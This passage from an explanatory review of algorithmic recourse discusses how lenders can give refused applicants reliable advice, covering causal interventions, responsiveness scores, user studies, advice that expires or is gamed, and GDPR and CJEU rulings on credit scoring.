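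For this applicant, the bank would need to add only one sentence, such as "You need £40,000 if you stay in your present job, or £45,000 if you move to a new one." This would still disclose much less than the full scoring rule.

### Effort and the rest of a person's life

The two banks imagined earlier gave the same applicant different nearest counterfactuals because their other customers differed. For recourse, distance is supposed to represent the effort a change takes, but other customers' records are a poor measure of how hard it is for this applicant to earn more. Barocas and colleagues think advice should reflect how much money, effort or time the person would need to make the change.

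Suppose a borrower could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If getting the raise would take six months of hard work, they may as well wait. If they need the money now and can start a better-paid job at once, raising their income is the better option, as long as resetting their time in the job doesn't cancel the gain. The borrower's features are the same in both situations, so the lender can't tell from them which option to recommend.

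Researchers have seldom checked their measures of distance against people's judgements. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) make the same point about metrics for counterfactual explanations in general. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier study in which distance correlated moderately with people's willingness to act. That correlation could arise even if people favoured only the smallest changes and were indifferent among the rest.

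The paper's test used 14 AI models in place of people. Each model rated, from 1 to 7, how willing it would be to carry out plans for getting a loan. All 14 tended to rate larger changes lower, but the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.76. Ratings by AI models are weak evidence about loan applicants, especially when they vary so much from model to model.

Advice can also be bad for reasons outside the lender's records. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance would be foolish to stay in the old one just to lengthen their time there. A higher income improves much else in a person's life, so it may be worth pursuing even when another change would bring approval sooner. Approval can also do harm. Ustun and colleagues consider a person likely to default. If the advice changes the model's prediction without making the person better able to repay, they end up with a debt they can't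 afford.

A lender could try to allow for all this by collecting data on applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues object that this would invade people's privacy in the name of respecting their autonomy. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, instead propose asking people, before the search begins, which features they can't change and how hard the others would be to change. The search then skips the features a person has ruled out and multiplies its measure of how hard each remaining feature is to change by a personal weight.

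In the simplest version, people only sort features into those they can and can't change. In the others, they also rank the changeable features by difficulty or score each one. Budde and colleagues expect people to answer honestly because those who lie get advice that doesn't suit them.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, ruling out features could substantially reduce how often the recommended action reversed the decision and how realistic the resulting record was. This is expected, since each feature a person rules out leaves fewer ways to get approved. If the loan applicant cares for a relative and can't earn more, for example, waiting is the only option left. Personal weights reduced both measures less, but they didn't stop the method from recommending the changes that people liked least.

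Ignoring these limits, though, makes recourse look more widely available than it is. Budde and colleagues found that taking them into account could reveal that the recommended actions were more demanding or less realistic for some social groups than for others, which a standard assessment would miss.

### Models that do not reward steady progress

People usually fall a little short of the exact figure in a letter or go past it. This does no harm if the model is monotonic, meaning that a change in the recommended direction never lowers a person's chances. The bank's points system is monotonic, but many trained models aren't. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have spent five or more.

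*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes real cases from a model trained on public credit data. One person was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them if they had cut this to between 65.1% and 67.7%, or to below 50.4%, but not if they had cut it to 55%. Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100, and the only income change that would have got them approved was a drop of at least 581.

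With such a model, a person who is told to use less credit may be refused again even after cutting their use by more than the letter asked. The lender could require the model to be monotonic, or check that approval holds throughout a range and state that range.

Most methods also assume that the only possible outcomes are approval and refusal. But a lender also sets an interest rate, and a cautious borrower may want a loan only below a certain rate. Advice on how to get an expensive loan doesn't tell them how to get a cheap one. Such advice also lets the lender choose which rate the borrower aims for, and it may choose the most profitable one. Finally, lenders retrain their models regularly, so good advice may be out of date by the time the person reapplies.

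### From nearest counterfactuals to minimal interventions

A counterfactual describes the features a person would need for a different decision, but not how to get them. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposes searching for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest counterfactual, and accounting for how each action affects the other features.

They describe those effects with a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each feature, that state how the feature depends on other features and on background factors missing from the record. In their example, a person has a salary $X_1$ and a bank balance $X_2$. The salary depends only on background factors $U_1$, while the balance also depends on the salary:

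$$X_1 = U_1,\qquad X_2 = 0.3\,X_1 + U_2$$

An action, or intervention, sets one or more features to new values. The equations for the other features still hold, so those features respond. Write $F$ for the equations, which turn background factors into features, and $F_A$ for the same equations after the action $A$. The recourse problem becomes

$$\min_{A}\;\mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=\text{approve},\quad x'=F_A\bigl(F^{-1}(x)\bigr),\quad A\in\mathcal{F}$$

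where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of feasible actions. Karimi and colleagues also allow a requirement that $x'$ be realistic. The main difference from Ustun and colleagues' problem is in the new record. There it was $x+a$, the old record with the person's own changes added. Here it also includes the consequences of those changes. To calculate it, one works backwards from the record to the person's background factors, applies the action, and then works forwards to the new features.

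In the example, a lender approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives

$$75{,}000 + 5\times 25{,}000 = 200{,}000$$

They are $25,000 short. If only one feature changes, they need either a salary of $100,000 (a 33% rise) or a balance of $30,000 (a 20% rise). By the chosen measure of distance, the higher balance is the nearest counterfactual.

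The causal model gives a different answer. Since 30% of the salary is $22,500, the applicant's background factor $U_2$ is $2,500. If the salary rises to $85,000, the balance becomes $0.3\times 85{,}000 + 2{,}500 = 28{,}000$, and the total is

$$85{,}000 + 5\times 28{,}000 = 225{,}000$$

A raise of $10,000, or about 13%, is therefore enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the total directly and another $1.50 through savings. The new record is further from the old one than the nearest counterfactual is, because both salary and balance have changed. But the applicant only has to get the raise, which by the paper's measure takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance.

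The example leaves out the year it takes, at the new salary, to save the extra $3,000, which is 30% of the raise. Someone who reapplied on the day of the raise would have a total of $210,000, and the lender would refuse them. The raise also counts as the easier action only because the paper divides each change by the feature's range, so the old problem of measuring effort remains. An applicant whose parents would lend them $5,000 would find the nearest counterfactual much easier to reach than getting the raise.

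Karimi and colleagues prove that making only the changes in a counterfactual will, in general, produce the record it describes only if the changed features don't affect any others. They also prove that, if the causal model is right and both actions are feasible, the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than the action taken directly from the nearest counterfactual.

They tested the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the older method recommended waiting six years. Theirs recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which in their causal model also shortened the loan to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people whom the model had classed as bad risks, the older advice required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. Nobody acted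 on the advice, so these differences were calculated within an assumed causal model, whose equations they had estimated from the same kind of data.

The causal approach also separates features that people can change directly from those that change only as a result of something else. People can't set their own credit score, but it may rise when their salary or savings do. A method that treats the score as immutable overlooks this possibility, and one that treats it as actionable may recommend something the person can't do.

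### When nobody knows the causal model

The main objection to this approach is that the true causal model is usually unknown. Karimi and colleagues accept this criticism but say it applies to any method that recommends actions. Ignoring causal effects means assuming that the features don't affect each other, or that people can hold them still without effort. That is also a causal assumption, and often a worse one. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025), more recent methods try to approximate the causal structure instead of assuming it is known.

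This is a good answer to anyone who prefers plain counterfactuals, but it doesn't make the advice reliable. If people in the salary example saved 10% of a raise instead of 30%, the extra $10,000 would add only $15,000 to the total, and the applicant would still be $10,000 short. Even if the average savings rate is correct, this applicant's rate could be different.

A bank doesn't need to estimate some of the most important dependencies, because it knows them from the definitions of its own features. A new job sets the time in that job to zero, and each year adds one to both age and time in the job. These facts are enough to avoid the mistake in the loan example. Karimi and colleagues mention that finding a better-paid job changes income and length of employment together, but their basic method doesn't cover such actions, which they leave to later work. The bank can handle them by listing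 "new job" and "wait a year" as actions and recording what each does to every feature. It can't work out from the definitions how likely the applicant is to find a job at £45,000.

### Whether the named features can change the outcome

American lenders often choose the reasons in their credit notices with LIME or with SHAP, a method that divides responsibility for a model's output among the features. A feature can contribute a lot to a refusal without giving the applicant a way to get approved, a problem Cheon and colleagues call "reasons without recourse." The feature may be impossible to change, or no value the applicant could reach may be enough to reverse the decision.

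They propose ranking features by a responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to a feature that would bring approval. Write $R_j(x)$ for all the records that a person could reach by acting on feature $j$, including any known effects on other features. The score is then

$$\mu_j(x)=\frac{\text{number of records in } R_j(x) \text{ that the model approves}}{\text{number of records in } R_j(x)}$$

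In their example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. The person could reduce their loans to two, one or none. The model would approve the person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. Finding a guarantor would bring approval, so the score for the guarantor is 1. The person can't change their age, so age scores 0. When a feature has too many possible values to list, one can estimate its score from a random sample of them.

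Cheon and colleagues applied this to three public credit datasets: heloc (5,842 people), german (1,000) and givemecredit (120,268). For each refused person, they produced explanations naming up to four features. These are the results for logistic regression, a common linear model:

| | heloc | german | givemecredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused people with no route to approval | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
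| Could get approval by acting on one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| Had to act on several features | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| LIME explanations with no feature that worked alone | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |
| SHAP explanations with no feature that worked alone | 77.3% | 100.0% | 46.8% |

The last two rows make the heloc results look worse than they are, because 59% of refused people had no single feature that would work, and even a perfect method would have failed them by this test. Some of them might have succeeded by changing two of the named features together. Of the 41% whom a single feature could have helped, SHAP named such a feature for a little over half, and LIME for fewer than one in five. A lack of workable features doesn't explain the german results, since nearly three-quarters of refused people could have got approval by acting on one feature, but SHAP never named it.

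Leaving out immutable features raised the share of SHAP explanations containing at least one useful feature from 22.7% to 29.7% for the heloc dataset and from zero to 34.9% for the german dataset. Most explanations still contained none, since a person may be able to change a feature without improving their outcome.

Explanations based on responsiveness scores named only useful features because Cheon and colleagues left out every feature with a score of zero. People for whom no single feature was useful got no such explanation. Cheon and colleagues suggest telling developers or regulators about people who have no way at all to change the decision, and warning the others not to assume that features work independently.

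The score is also a poor measure of how much effort a change takes. The paper suggests loose limits on what is possible, such as an income of up to a billion. Under the bank's points system, almost every income in that range leads to approval, so income would score close to 1 even for an applicant with no prospect of a raise. A score of zero is more informative because it means that changing that feature alone can't work, however hard the person tries. Cheon and colleagues offer a version that accounts for how hard each change is, but the lender would again have to find this out for each person.

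### What happens when people use the advice

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested whether counterfactuals help people reapply successfully. Participants acted as career counsellors to fictional students whom a model had rejected for internships. Each student had a rating of zero to five stars in four skills. The counsellor chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters, and each course added one star. The students were struggling to pay rent, so they needed to be accepted soon. The model's inputs did not include the rent or the timetable.

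In the first experiment, participants sometimes saw a counterfactual, which gave star ratings that would have been enough, and sometimes saw reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. Following the counterfactual exactly took some students two semesters, the shortest time possible, but took others three, although different courses would have taken them two. The analysis covered 100 participants.

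Participants got 78.5% of students accepted with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes, a difference that could easily be chance. When the timetable suited the counterfactual, successful plans took an average of 2.00 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.08 with reason codes. When it didn't, they took 2.90 and 2.47 semesters, respectively, because most participants followed the counterfactual closely even though it made the student wait. With reason codes, they more often looked for a compromise between skills and time. Yet 74% said they preferred counterfactuals, mainly because they were specific.

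In the second experiment, bars of different lengths showed participants how much each skill mattered. The bars did no better than the plain list, and plans took slightly longer when the timetable was awkward. In the third, 102 participants saw either two counterfactuals or reason codes. Two counterfactuals led to more acceptances, 88.1% against 72.3%. If one of the two fitted the timetable, participants usually found it, and their plans were faster than with reason codes. If neither did, successful plans took 2.95 semesters, against 2.36 with reason codes.

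These results support offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, but they also show that a longer list helps only if it contains something the person can use. Otherwise, people may act on a listed change when a better one exists.

The experiments don't show how often this happens in real life. Upadhyay and colleagues designed the awkward timetables so that the counterfactuals would fit badly, and participants were advising invented students rather than acting for themselves. The reason codes were also better than those in many credit notices. They ranked skills by their true weights in a simple model, and participants knew that more stars could only help. A vague credit notice gives much less guidance and may name a feature that can't change the outcome.

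## Recourse: whether the advice still holds when the person returns

Advice about recourse has to stay true for as long as it takes someone to follow it. A raise may take a year and a degree several years, and in that time the bank may retrain its model or change its pass mark. Suppose the loan applicant follows one of the plans in the earlier table, staying in their job for a year and getting a raise to £35,000, which earns them exactly 6 points. If the bank has since raised the pass mark to 7, it refuses them again.

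Wachter and colleagues wrote that a counterfactual can guide a person's plans if the model and its environment change little over time, or if the decision-maker keeps an "artificially frozen" model for that person, so that the same model judges the person's first and later applications. They also suggested that decision-makers could agree by contract to give the desired result to applicants who meet the stated terms within a set period.

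With a frozen model, any route that would have worked still works, including routes left out of the letter, whereas a contract covers only the terms in the letter but holds even if the bank overlooked a side effect. For example, if a bank had promised a loan at an income of £40,000, with no other terms, it would have to lend to an applicant who reached that income by changing jobs, even though its own rule would give them only 5 points. Either way, the bank risks having to lend under rules it no longer trusts.

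### How advice goes out of date

Take a linear model, like the bank's points system. Write $w_0$ for today's weights and $x_0$ for the features the person would have if they could follow the advice today. Write $w_1$ and $x_1$ for the weights and features on the day they return. Their score then differs from the one the bank expected by

$$w_1\cdot x_1 - w_0\cdot x_0 = (w_1-w_0)\cdot x_1 + w_0\cdot(x_1-x_0)$$

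The first term comes from the bank's new weights, and the second from changes in the person's features that the advice did not account for. The pass mark can also change.

Researchers studied changes to the model first, and *Setting the Right Expectations* (Fonseca, Bell and colleagues, 2023) describes this early work. Ferrario and Loi called it an "unfortunate counterfactual event" when a model update invalidates advice that someone has already received. Rawal and colleagues examined what happens to advice when the data change over time, differ between places or are corrected. They found a trade-off between keeping advice easy to act on and making it robust to such changes.

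Retraining can invalidate advice even if the data stay the same. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, simulated people who had followed the nearest counterfactual, then applied other models trained on the same data and about as accurate as the original. The original model accepted nearly everyone, while the others accepted 60% of people in one simulation, 67% and 76% in two more, and everyone in the fourth. The nearest counterfactual takes a person only just past the threshold, where equally good models are likely to disagree.

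The obvious remedy is a safety margin. According to Ceccon and colleagues, Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed in 2021 to look for advice that survives the worst case within a set of possible changes to the model. In its simplest form, the problem is

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_{w+\delta}(x')=\text{approve for every }\delta\in\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes to guard against. If the bank in the loan example wanted to allow for a pass mark of 7, it would advise an income of £45,000 instead of £40,000. The applicant would then have to earn £5,000 more than they might need, and they would still have no protection against a pass mark of 8.

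A fixed margin also stops being enough if the applicant's circumstances steadily worsen. Suppose a lender wants applicants to have £500 a month left after bills. Someone who has £400 is told they need £100 more, but rising rent reduces what they have left by £10 every month. If they find the extra £100 after a year, they have only £380. Advice to find £150 would have worked for five months and then failed too. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) prove in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that, for any fixed margin, some combination of trend and delay makes the advice fail, even if the model never changes. If there is no trend, advice that is best today for a group of similar people remains best later.

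Researchers tested whether advice still holds over time on simulated populations of 10,000 people over 100 time steps. A model trained at the start refused some people, and 250 of the people it refused received advice from methods with a built-in margin. The stronger the trend, the fewer people the advice still helped halfway through the simulation.

Asking for new advice on returning doesn't solve the problem, because the new advice also takes time to follow. De Toni and colleagues forecast what the person's features may be when they expect to return. Their method draws many possible futures from the forecast and looks for an action that takes little effort and works even in the worst of them. This made advice more durable in their simulations, but it depends on the forecast, and a bank that can reasonably guess next year's wages still can't reliably predict a recession.

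### More applicants than places

The discussion so far assumes that one applicant's success does not affect anyone else's. That is roughly true of a bank that lends to everyone above its pass mark, but not of an employer with ten vacancies or a lender with a fixed budget. There, the pass mark is the score of the lowest-ranked successful applicant, and it rises when other people improve.

Fonseca and colleagues simulated this with 100 initial applicants and ten places in each of 50 rounds. Between eight and twelve new people joined in every round. Those who failed learned how to reach the score that had just been enough, and some of them acted on it. The researchers measured what they call recourse reliability. If $C$ is the set of people who acted on advice and reached the previous round's pass mark, and $K$ is the set who got a place, then

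$$\text{reliability}=\frac{|C\cap K|}{|C|}\;\le\;\frac{\text{number of places}}{|C|}$$

The upper limit follows because the number of people accepted cannot exceed the number of places. If 30 people reach the old pass mark and there are 10 places, at least 20 of them will not get one, even if the advice was accurate when they received it.

Reliability was high in only a few settings. It fell close to zero when everyone who acted matched the advice exactly, each rejected applicant had at least a 50% chance of acting in any round, and at least nine new people joined each round. In other settings the pass mark fell, so the advice worked but people did more than they needed to. Fonseca and colleagues warn that systems that ignore these changes may be "falsely promising a reward to individuals for their efforts". They suggest that decision-makers measure reliability and tell people how uncertain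 the advice is.

Ceccon and colleagues try to give advice that holds for a stated number of rounds. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. One part of the program chooses the score that rejected applicants should aim for, and another finds changes that reach it, favouring the easier ones. The simulated applicants are more realistic than those of Fonseca and colleagues because they may give up after repeated failures, make only some of the recommended changes, or wait before applying again.

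Advice that aimed for the last pass mark, the usual practice, had a reliability of about 0.4, so more than half of the people who followed it still failed. Ceccon and colleagues regarded 0.8 as high. Adding a fixed margin made advice more reliable, but fewer people managed to follow it. The learned targets balanced reliability and ease of following better in all four settings tested. With reliability held at about 0.95, the share of people who carried out the advice and reapplied fell as the period for which the advice had to stay valid increased from one round to five.

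This method can't create more places. It makes advice reliable partly by setting targets that fewer people can reach, so some applicants who would have tried and failed will not try. That is more honest than telling all 30 people they need a score that will get only ten of them accepted. Even at a reliability of 0.8, one in five people who do everything asked is rejected, so the advice is only a forecast. To guarantee acceptance, the decision-maker would have to reserve places for people who return, possibly ahead of better new applicants.

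### Approval without improvement

Advice can be bad even if the bank honors it, because following it can change a model's decision without changing what the decision-maker cares about. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a car insurer whose model has learned that minivans have fewer accidents. This is because careful drivers tend to buy them, so a reckless driver who buys one gets a better score without driving any more safely.

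In a 2022 paper, König and colleagues give the example of a hospital that admits visitors without a test certificate only if a model predicts that they do not have Covid. The model relies partly on symptoms, because infected people tend to cough. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in, but is as infectious as before. Vaccination, by contrast, lowers the risk of infection. They call the change in the decision "acceptance" and the change in the real outcome "improvement".

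The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose a bank looks only at whether an applicant's account held at least £500 at the end of last month. Of the applicants whose account did, 90% would repay a loan, compared with 40% of the rest. The bank requires a 70% chance of repayment, so it approves the first group and refuses the second. It truthfully tells the second group that £500 at the end of the month would have been enough. They can meet this condition by borrowing £500 from a relative for a day. The bank then approves them, but they are no more likely to repay, because the low balance was only a symptom of being short of money.

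Searching for minimal interventions, as Karimi and colleagues proposed, doesn't prevent this, because it still aims at the model's decision. König and colleagues aim at the outcome instead. Write $Y$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the person would repay, and $do(A)$ for carrying out the action $A$. They look for

$$\min_A\;\mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \gamma(A)=P\bigl(Y=1 \text{ afterwards}\mid x,\,do(A)\bigr)\ge\bar\gamma$$

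where $\bar\gamma$ is the chance of success that the person wants. The model's decision does not appear in the condition. Since changing a symptom can't raise $\gamma$, the method recommends only actions on causes of the outcome. One version estimates the effect for the individual and needs a full causal model. Another needs only a diagram of what causes what, and estimates the average effect for people who share the features that the action doesn't influence.

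People also want to know whether they will be approved. If the bank's scores are accurate for people who have followed the advice, their average score is $\gamma$. Write $\eta$ for the share who get approved and $\tau$ for the threshold. Approved people score at most 1 and refused people at most $\tau$, so $\gamma\le\eta+(1-\eta)\tau$, which gives

$$\eta\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

If the recommended actions raise an applicant's chance of repayment to 95% ($\gamma=0.95$) and the bank's approval threshold is 0.5, at least 90% of applicants who take those actions get approved. A more cautious bank with a threshold of 0.9 could guarantee approval for only 50%. To guarantee 90%, it would have to recommend actions that raise the chance of repayment to 99%.

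König and colleagues compared the methods on simulated people. In one simulation, every feature was a cause of the outcome. In another, a model judged programming skill from experience, education and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The two methods that account for causes both had a target of 95%.

| Simulation | Kind of advice | Outcome good afterwards | Accepted by the same model | Accepted by retrained models | Average cost |
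|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | Nearest counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Minimal intervention | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Programming skill | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| | Minimal intervention | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |

In the skill simulation, the older methods recommended polishing GitHub profiles, which got everyone accepted without making anyone qualified. The first simulation had no symptoms to manipulate, but the older methods still improved fewer than half of the outcomes because they stopped once the predicted chance reached 50%.

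Improvement was harder, especially in the skill simulation, where it meant gaining experience or a degree. The size of the difference depends on how difficult the researchers assumed each change to be, but its direction is plausible. An applicant who needs a loan this month may reasonably prefer the easier route. König and colleagues reply that a bank that guarantees approval for changes that don't bring real improvement makes a "binding commitment to misclassification", and that if the bank guarantees nothing, people's effort may be wasted when it updates its model. They accept that gaming can be justified if the model is doing something morally questionable.

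A more practical objection is that banks seldom know what causes people to repay. In the loan example, a longer time in the job may make people's finances more secure, or it may just be common among people who were already reliable. In either case, long tenure and repayment go together in the bank's records. If the second explanation is right, an applicant who stays two more years because of the letter gains points without becoming more likely to repay. König and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like Karimi and colleagues', needs causal knowledge that is rarely available.

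### When many people follow the same advice

If enough people take an easy route that the advice recommends, their actions can destroy the pattern the advice relied on. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect. Earlier research on retraining had looked at changes from outside, such as newer data, rather than changes caused by the advice itself.

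In the example of the £500 balance, suppose all 100 refused applicants borrow the money for a day, and the bank later learns who repaid its loans. Of the 200 people with £500 in their accounts, 130 repay. That is 65%, below the 70% the bank requires, so an updated model refuses everyone with £500, including people who never needed the advice. The first applicants to return may still get loans, because the bank has to see some of them default before it can update the model.

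A short calculation shows how many people it takes. Among applicants with features $x$, let $s$ be the share who have those features because they followed advice. Let $p_{\text{old}}$ be the repayment rate of the others and $p_{\text{ret}}$ that of the people who return after following it. The updated model approves them all only if

$$(1-s)\,p_{\text{old}}+s\,p_{\text{ret}}\ge\tau$$

If $p_{\text{ret}}$ is below the threshold, the advice works only while $s$ is at most $(p_{\text{old}}-\tau)/(p_{\text{old}}-p_{\text{ret}})$. In the example, that limit is $0.2/0.5$, or 40%, so the advice fails once 67 of the 100 have followed it. If $p_{\text{old}}$ is barely above the threshold, as it tends to be for nearest counterfactuals, the limit is close to zero.

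König and colleagues call a method of giving advice performatively valid if the best updated model approves every case that the original model approved, whatever the mix of old and returning applicants in the new data. They prove that this holds if knowing whether someone followed the advice doesn't help predict their outcome once their new features are known. Provided the causal model leaves out no shared hidden cause, this condition can fail only if the advice tells people to change an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom, or if the original decision or the choice of advice depended on such an effect.

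The second problem can arise even when the advice recommends a real improvement. In one of the paper's examples, an employer considers whether applicants have a degree and whether they are active on GitHub. Of the applicants with a degree, 55% are qualified, which meets the employer's threshold of 50%. Among those without a degree, all the qualified applicants and none of the others are active on GitHub, so the employer rejects the inactive ones and advises them to get a degree. Getting one raises their chance of being qualified from zero to about 18%. But they have little of a hidden trait the paper calls autonomy, and they are still much less likely to be qualified than other graduates. Once returning applicants make up more than about 14% of those with a degree, an updated model rejects all graduates who are active on GitHub.

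Unlike an average for everyone with a degree, an individual estimate of improvement would have revealed this problem before anyone enrolled, because an 18% chance is far below any sensible target.

A decision-maker can rule out both problems by basing its decisions and its advice only on causes. That may make its predictions much less accurate, because symptoms are often informative. If it keeps using symptoms to decide, advice to change only causes still stays valid under either of two conditions:

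- The hidden influences on the outcome and its effects are drawn afresh before the person returns. König and colleagues' example is a psychiatric patient who asks for a day outside, where the risk depends partly on the mood of the day.
- The hidden influences stay the same, and the person's features reveal as much about them after the change as before. This holds, for example, if every feature is a weighted sum of its causes plus a fixed personal amount. It fails in the degree example, because GitHub activity reveals autonomy only in people without a degree.

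The researchers tested the methods in five artificial settings and one based on real data about students' marks in their first year at college. In each, they updated the model on data that included people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of those people fell by nearly 80% under both nearest counterfactuals and minimal interventions. The rate did not change under improvement-focused advice in any setting, even where the theory does not guarantee this.

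These figures show how bad the problem can get, not how bad it usually is. The researchers made symptoms easier to change than causes, so the older methods always recommended changing symptoms, and they assumed that everyone acted on the advice. If only a few refused applicants follow the advice in a bank's letter, the bank's next model will hardly change. The bank could also record who followed its advice and treat them separately when it retrains the model. In the £500 example, that would protect the people who always had the money, but the bank would refuse the returning applicants because, as a group, they have a 40% chance of repaying.

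### What a decision-maker owes people who follow its advice

People give up time and money to follow advice. Huang and Grote describe two accounts of why this matters morally. In one, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that recourse is a basic good because people live over time and have to plan their lives. Planning requires a society that is predictable enough, that people can understand, and that can correct its mistakes. Someone may need a loan to buy a van and the van to run a business, so a second refusal can ruin several plans at once. On this account, people need good reason to expect that following the advice will work, and succeeding by luck is not enough. Ceccon and colleagues draw on the same work to argue that recourse should either be permanent or have an explicit expiry date.

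Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) begin with the capability approach, which looks at the real options people have as well as what they achieve. A capability is a real opportunity to have something a person may value, such as a job or good health. Advice adds to someone's options only if they can carry it out and the choices are varied enough to suit their time and means. An offer that expires in three months is not a real option for an applicant who needs a year to get a raise.

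A bank can combine the firm commitment that the first account favours with the choice of routes that the second favours. It could write to the loan applicant, "We will approve you if you apply within two years, have no new defaults, and earn either £40,000 in your present job or £45,000 in a new one." The expiry date limits the bank's risk, and so do the income requirements if earning more actually makes people more likely to repay.

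But reliable advice also gives the decision-maker more influence over how people live. Huang and Grote note that institutions can use recourse to steer people's financial and educational choices, and that some would find this paternalistic even when the changes seem to benefit the person. König and colleagues add that an institution may steer applicants towards whatever makes its model more accurate or serves its own goals.

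Improvement-focused advice does not remove this worry, because the decision-maker decides what counts as improvement. A bank that wants repayment might correctly calculate that a student nurse would be more likely to repay if she left her course for a full-time job, and promise her a loan if she did. To get the loan, she would have to give up the career she wanted. If the bank also promised her an option compatible with her course, such as a smaller loan or a guarantor, she could decide for herself whether to leave.

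## What the law requires for each purpose

A bank that doesn't want to explain its decision will tell a loan applicant only what the law requires. In the European Union, most of the relevant rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles personal data. American lenders follow older, narrower rules about credit, and neither set of rules mentions counterfactual explanations.

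### The GDPR as it looked in 2017

Wachter and colleagues examined what the GDPR requires for each purpose. The main provisions for understanding a decision are Articles 13 to 15. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation to tell people that it makes automated decisions, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. It must do this when it collects their data, or within a month if the data come from someone else. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information at any time.

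Wachter and colleagues concluded that a general description would satisfy all three articles, because two of them require a notice before the decision, which can't explain it, and Article 15 repeats their wording. The EU's data protection authorities also said in their guidelines that Article 15 called for information about consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". On this reading, the bank in the loan example could have met the requirement with a web page listing income, defaults, time in the job and age as factors.

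The main provision for contesting a decision is Article 22, which prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The only exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision.

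Wachter and colleagues found that the right to contest a decision didn't come with a right to the information a person would need to do so. Articles 13 to 15 refer to other paragraphs of Article 22 but not to the one on contesting, so a bank apparently didn't have to mention that right. People could have wrong data corrected under Article 16, but the bank didn't have to say which entries had influenced its decision. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, mentions a right to an explanation, but recitals aren't binding, and the European Parliament had failed to get similar words into the binding text.

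The regulation also doesn't specify what happens once someone contests a decision. A member of staff might decide afresh, decide with the model's help, or check the data and run the model again. The model could conceivably make the new decision with nobody involved. If a person makes the new decision, Article 22 no longer protects the applicant, because the decision isn't solely automated. If that person ignores the model, an explanation of the model's refusal has little practical use.

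Wachter and colleagues found nothing in the GDPR that requires explanations for recourse. The closest thing was a suggestion in the guidelines that insurers could give customers tips on lowering their premiums.

Selbst and Powles read the same articles differently in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017). They argued that a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, even if it isn't called one. They wanted courts to interpret it by its function, so that the information would at least enable people to use their other rights, including the right to contest. Their disagreement with Wachter and colleagues, who gave weight to what the drafters had left out, was largely about method. EU courts consider an article's purpose as well as its wording, which favoured Selbst and Powles's emphasis on what the rights were for.

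### When a credit score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on EU law, has since ruled on two disputes about credit scores. The first involved SCHUFA, a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

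If that were right, OQ could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have made a "decision", while the lender had made the decision but generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated. In December 2023, the CJEU (2023) closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score itself significantly affected people.

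The ruling covers scores on which a third party "draws strongly". SCHUFA's scoring was therefore unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applied, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided one. The CJEU added that a law authorising automated decisions must also protect people's right to challenge them and require organisations to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data.

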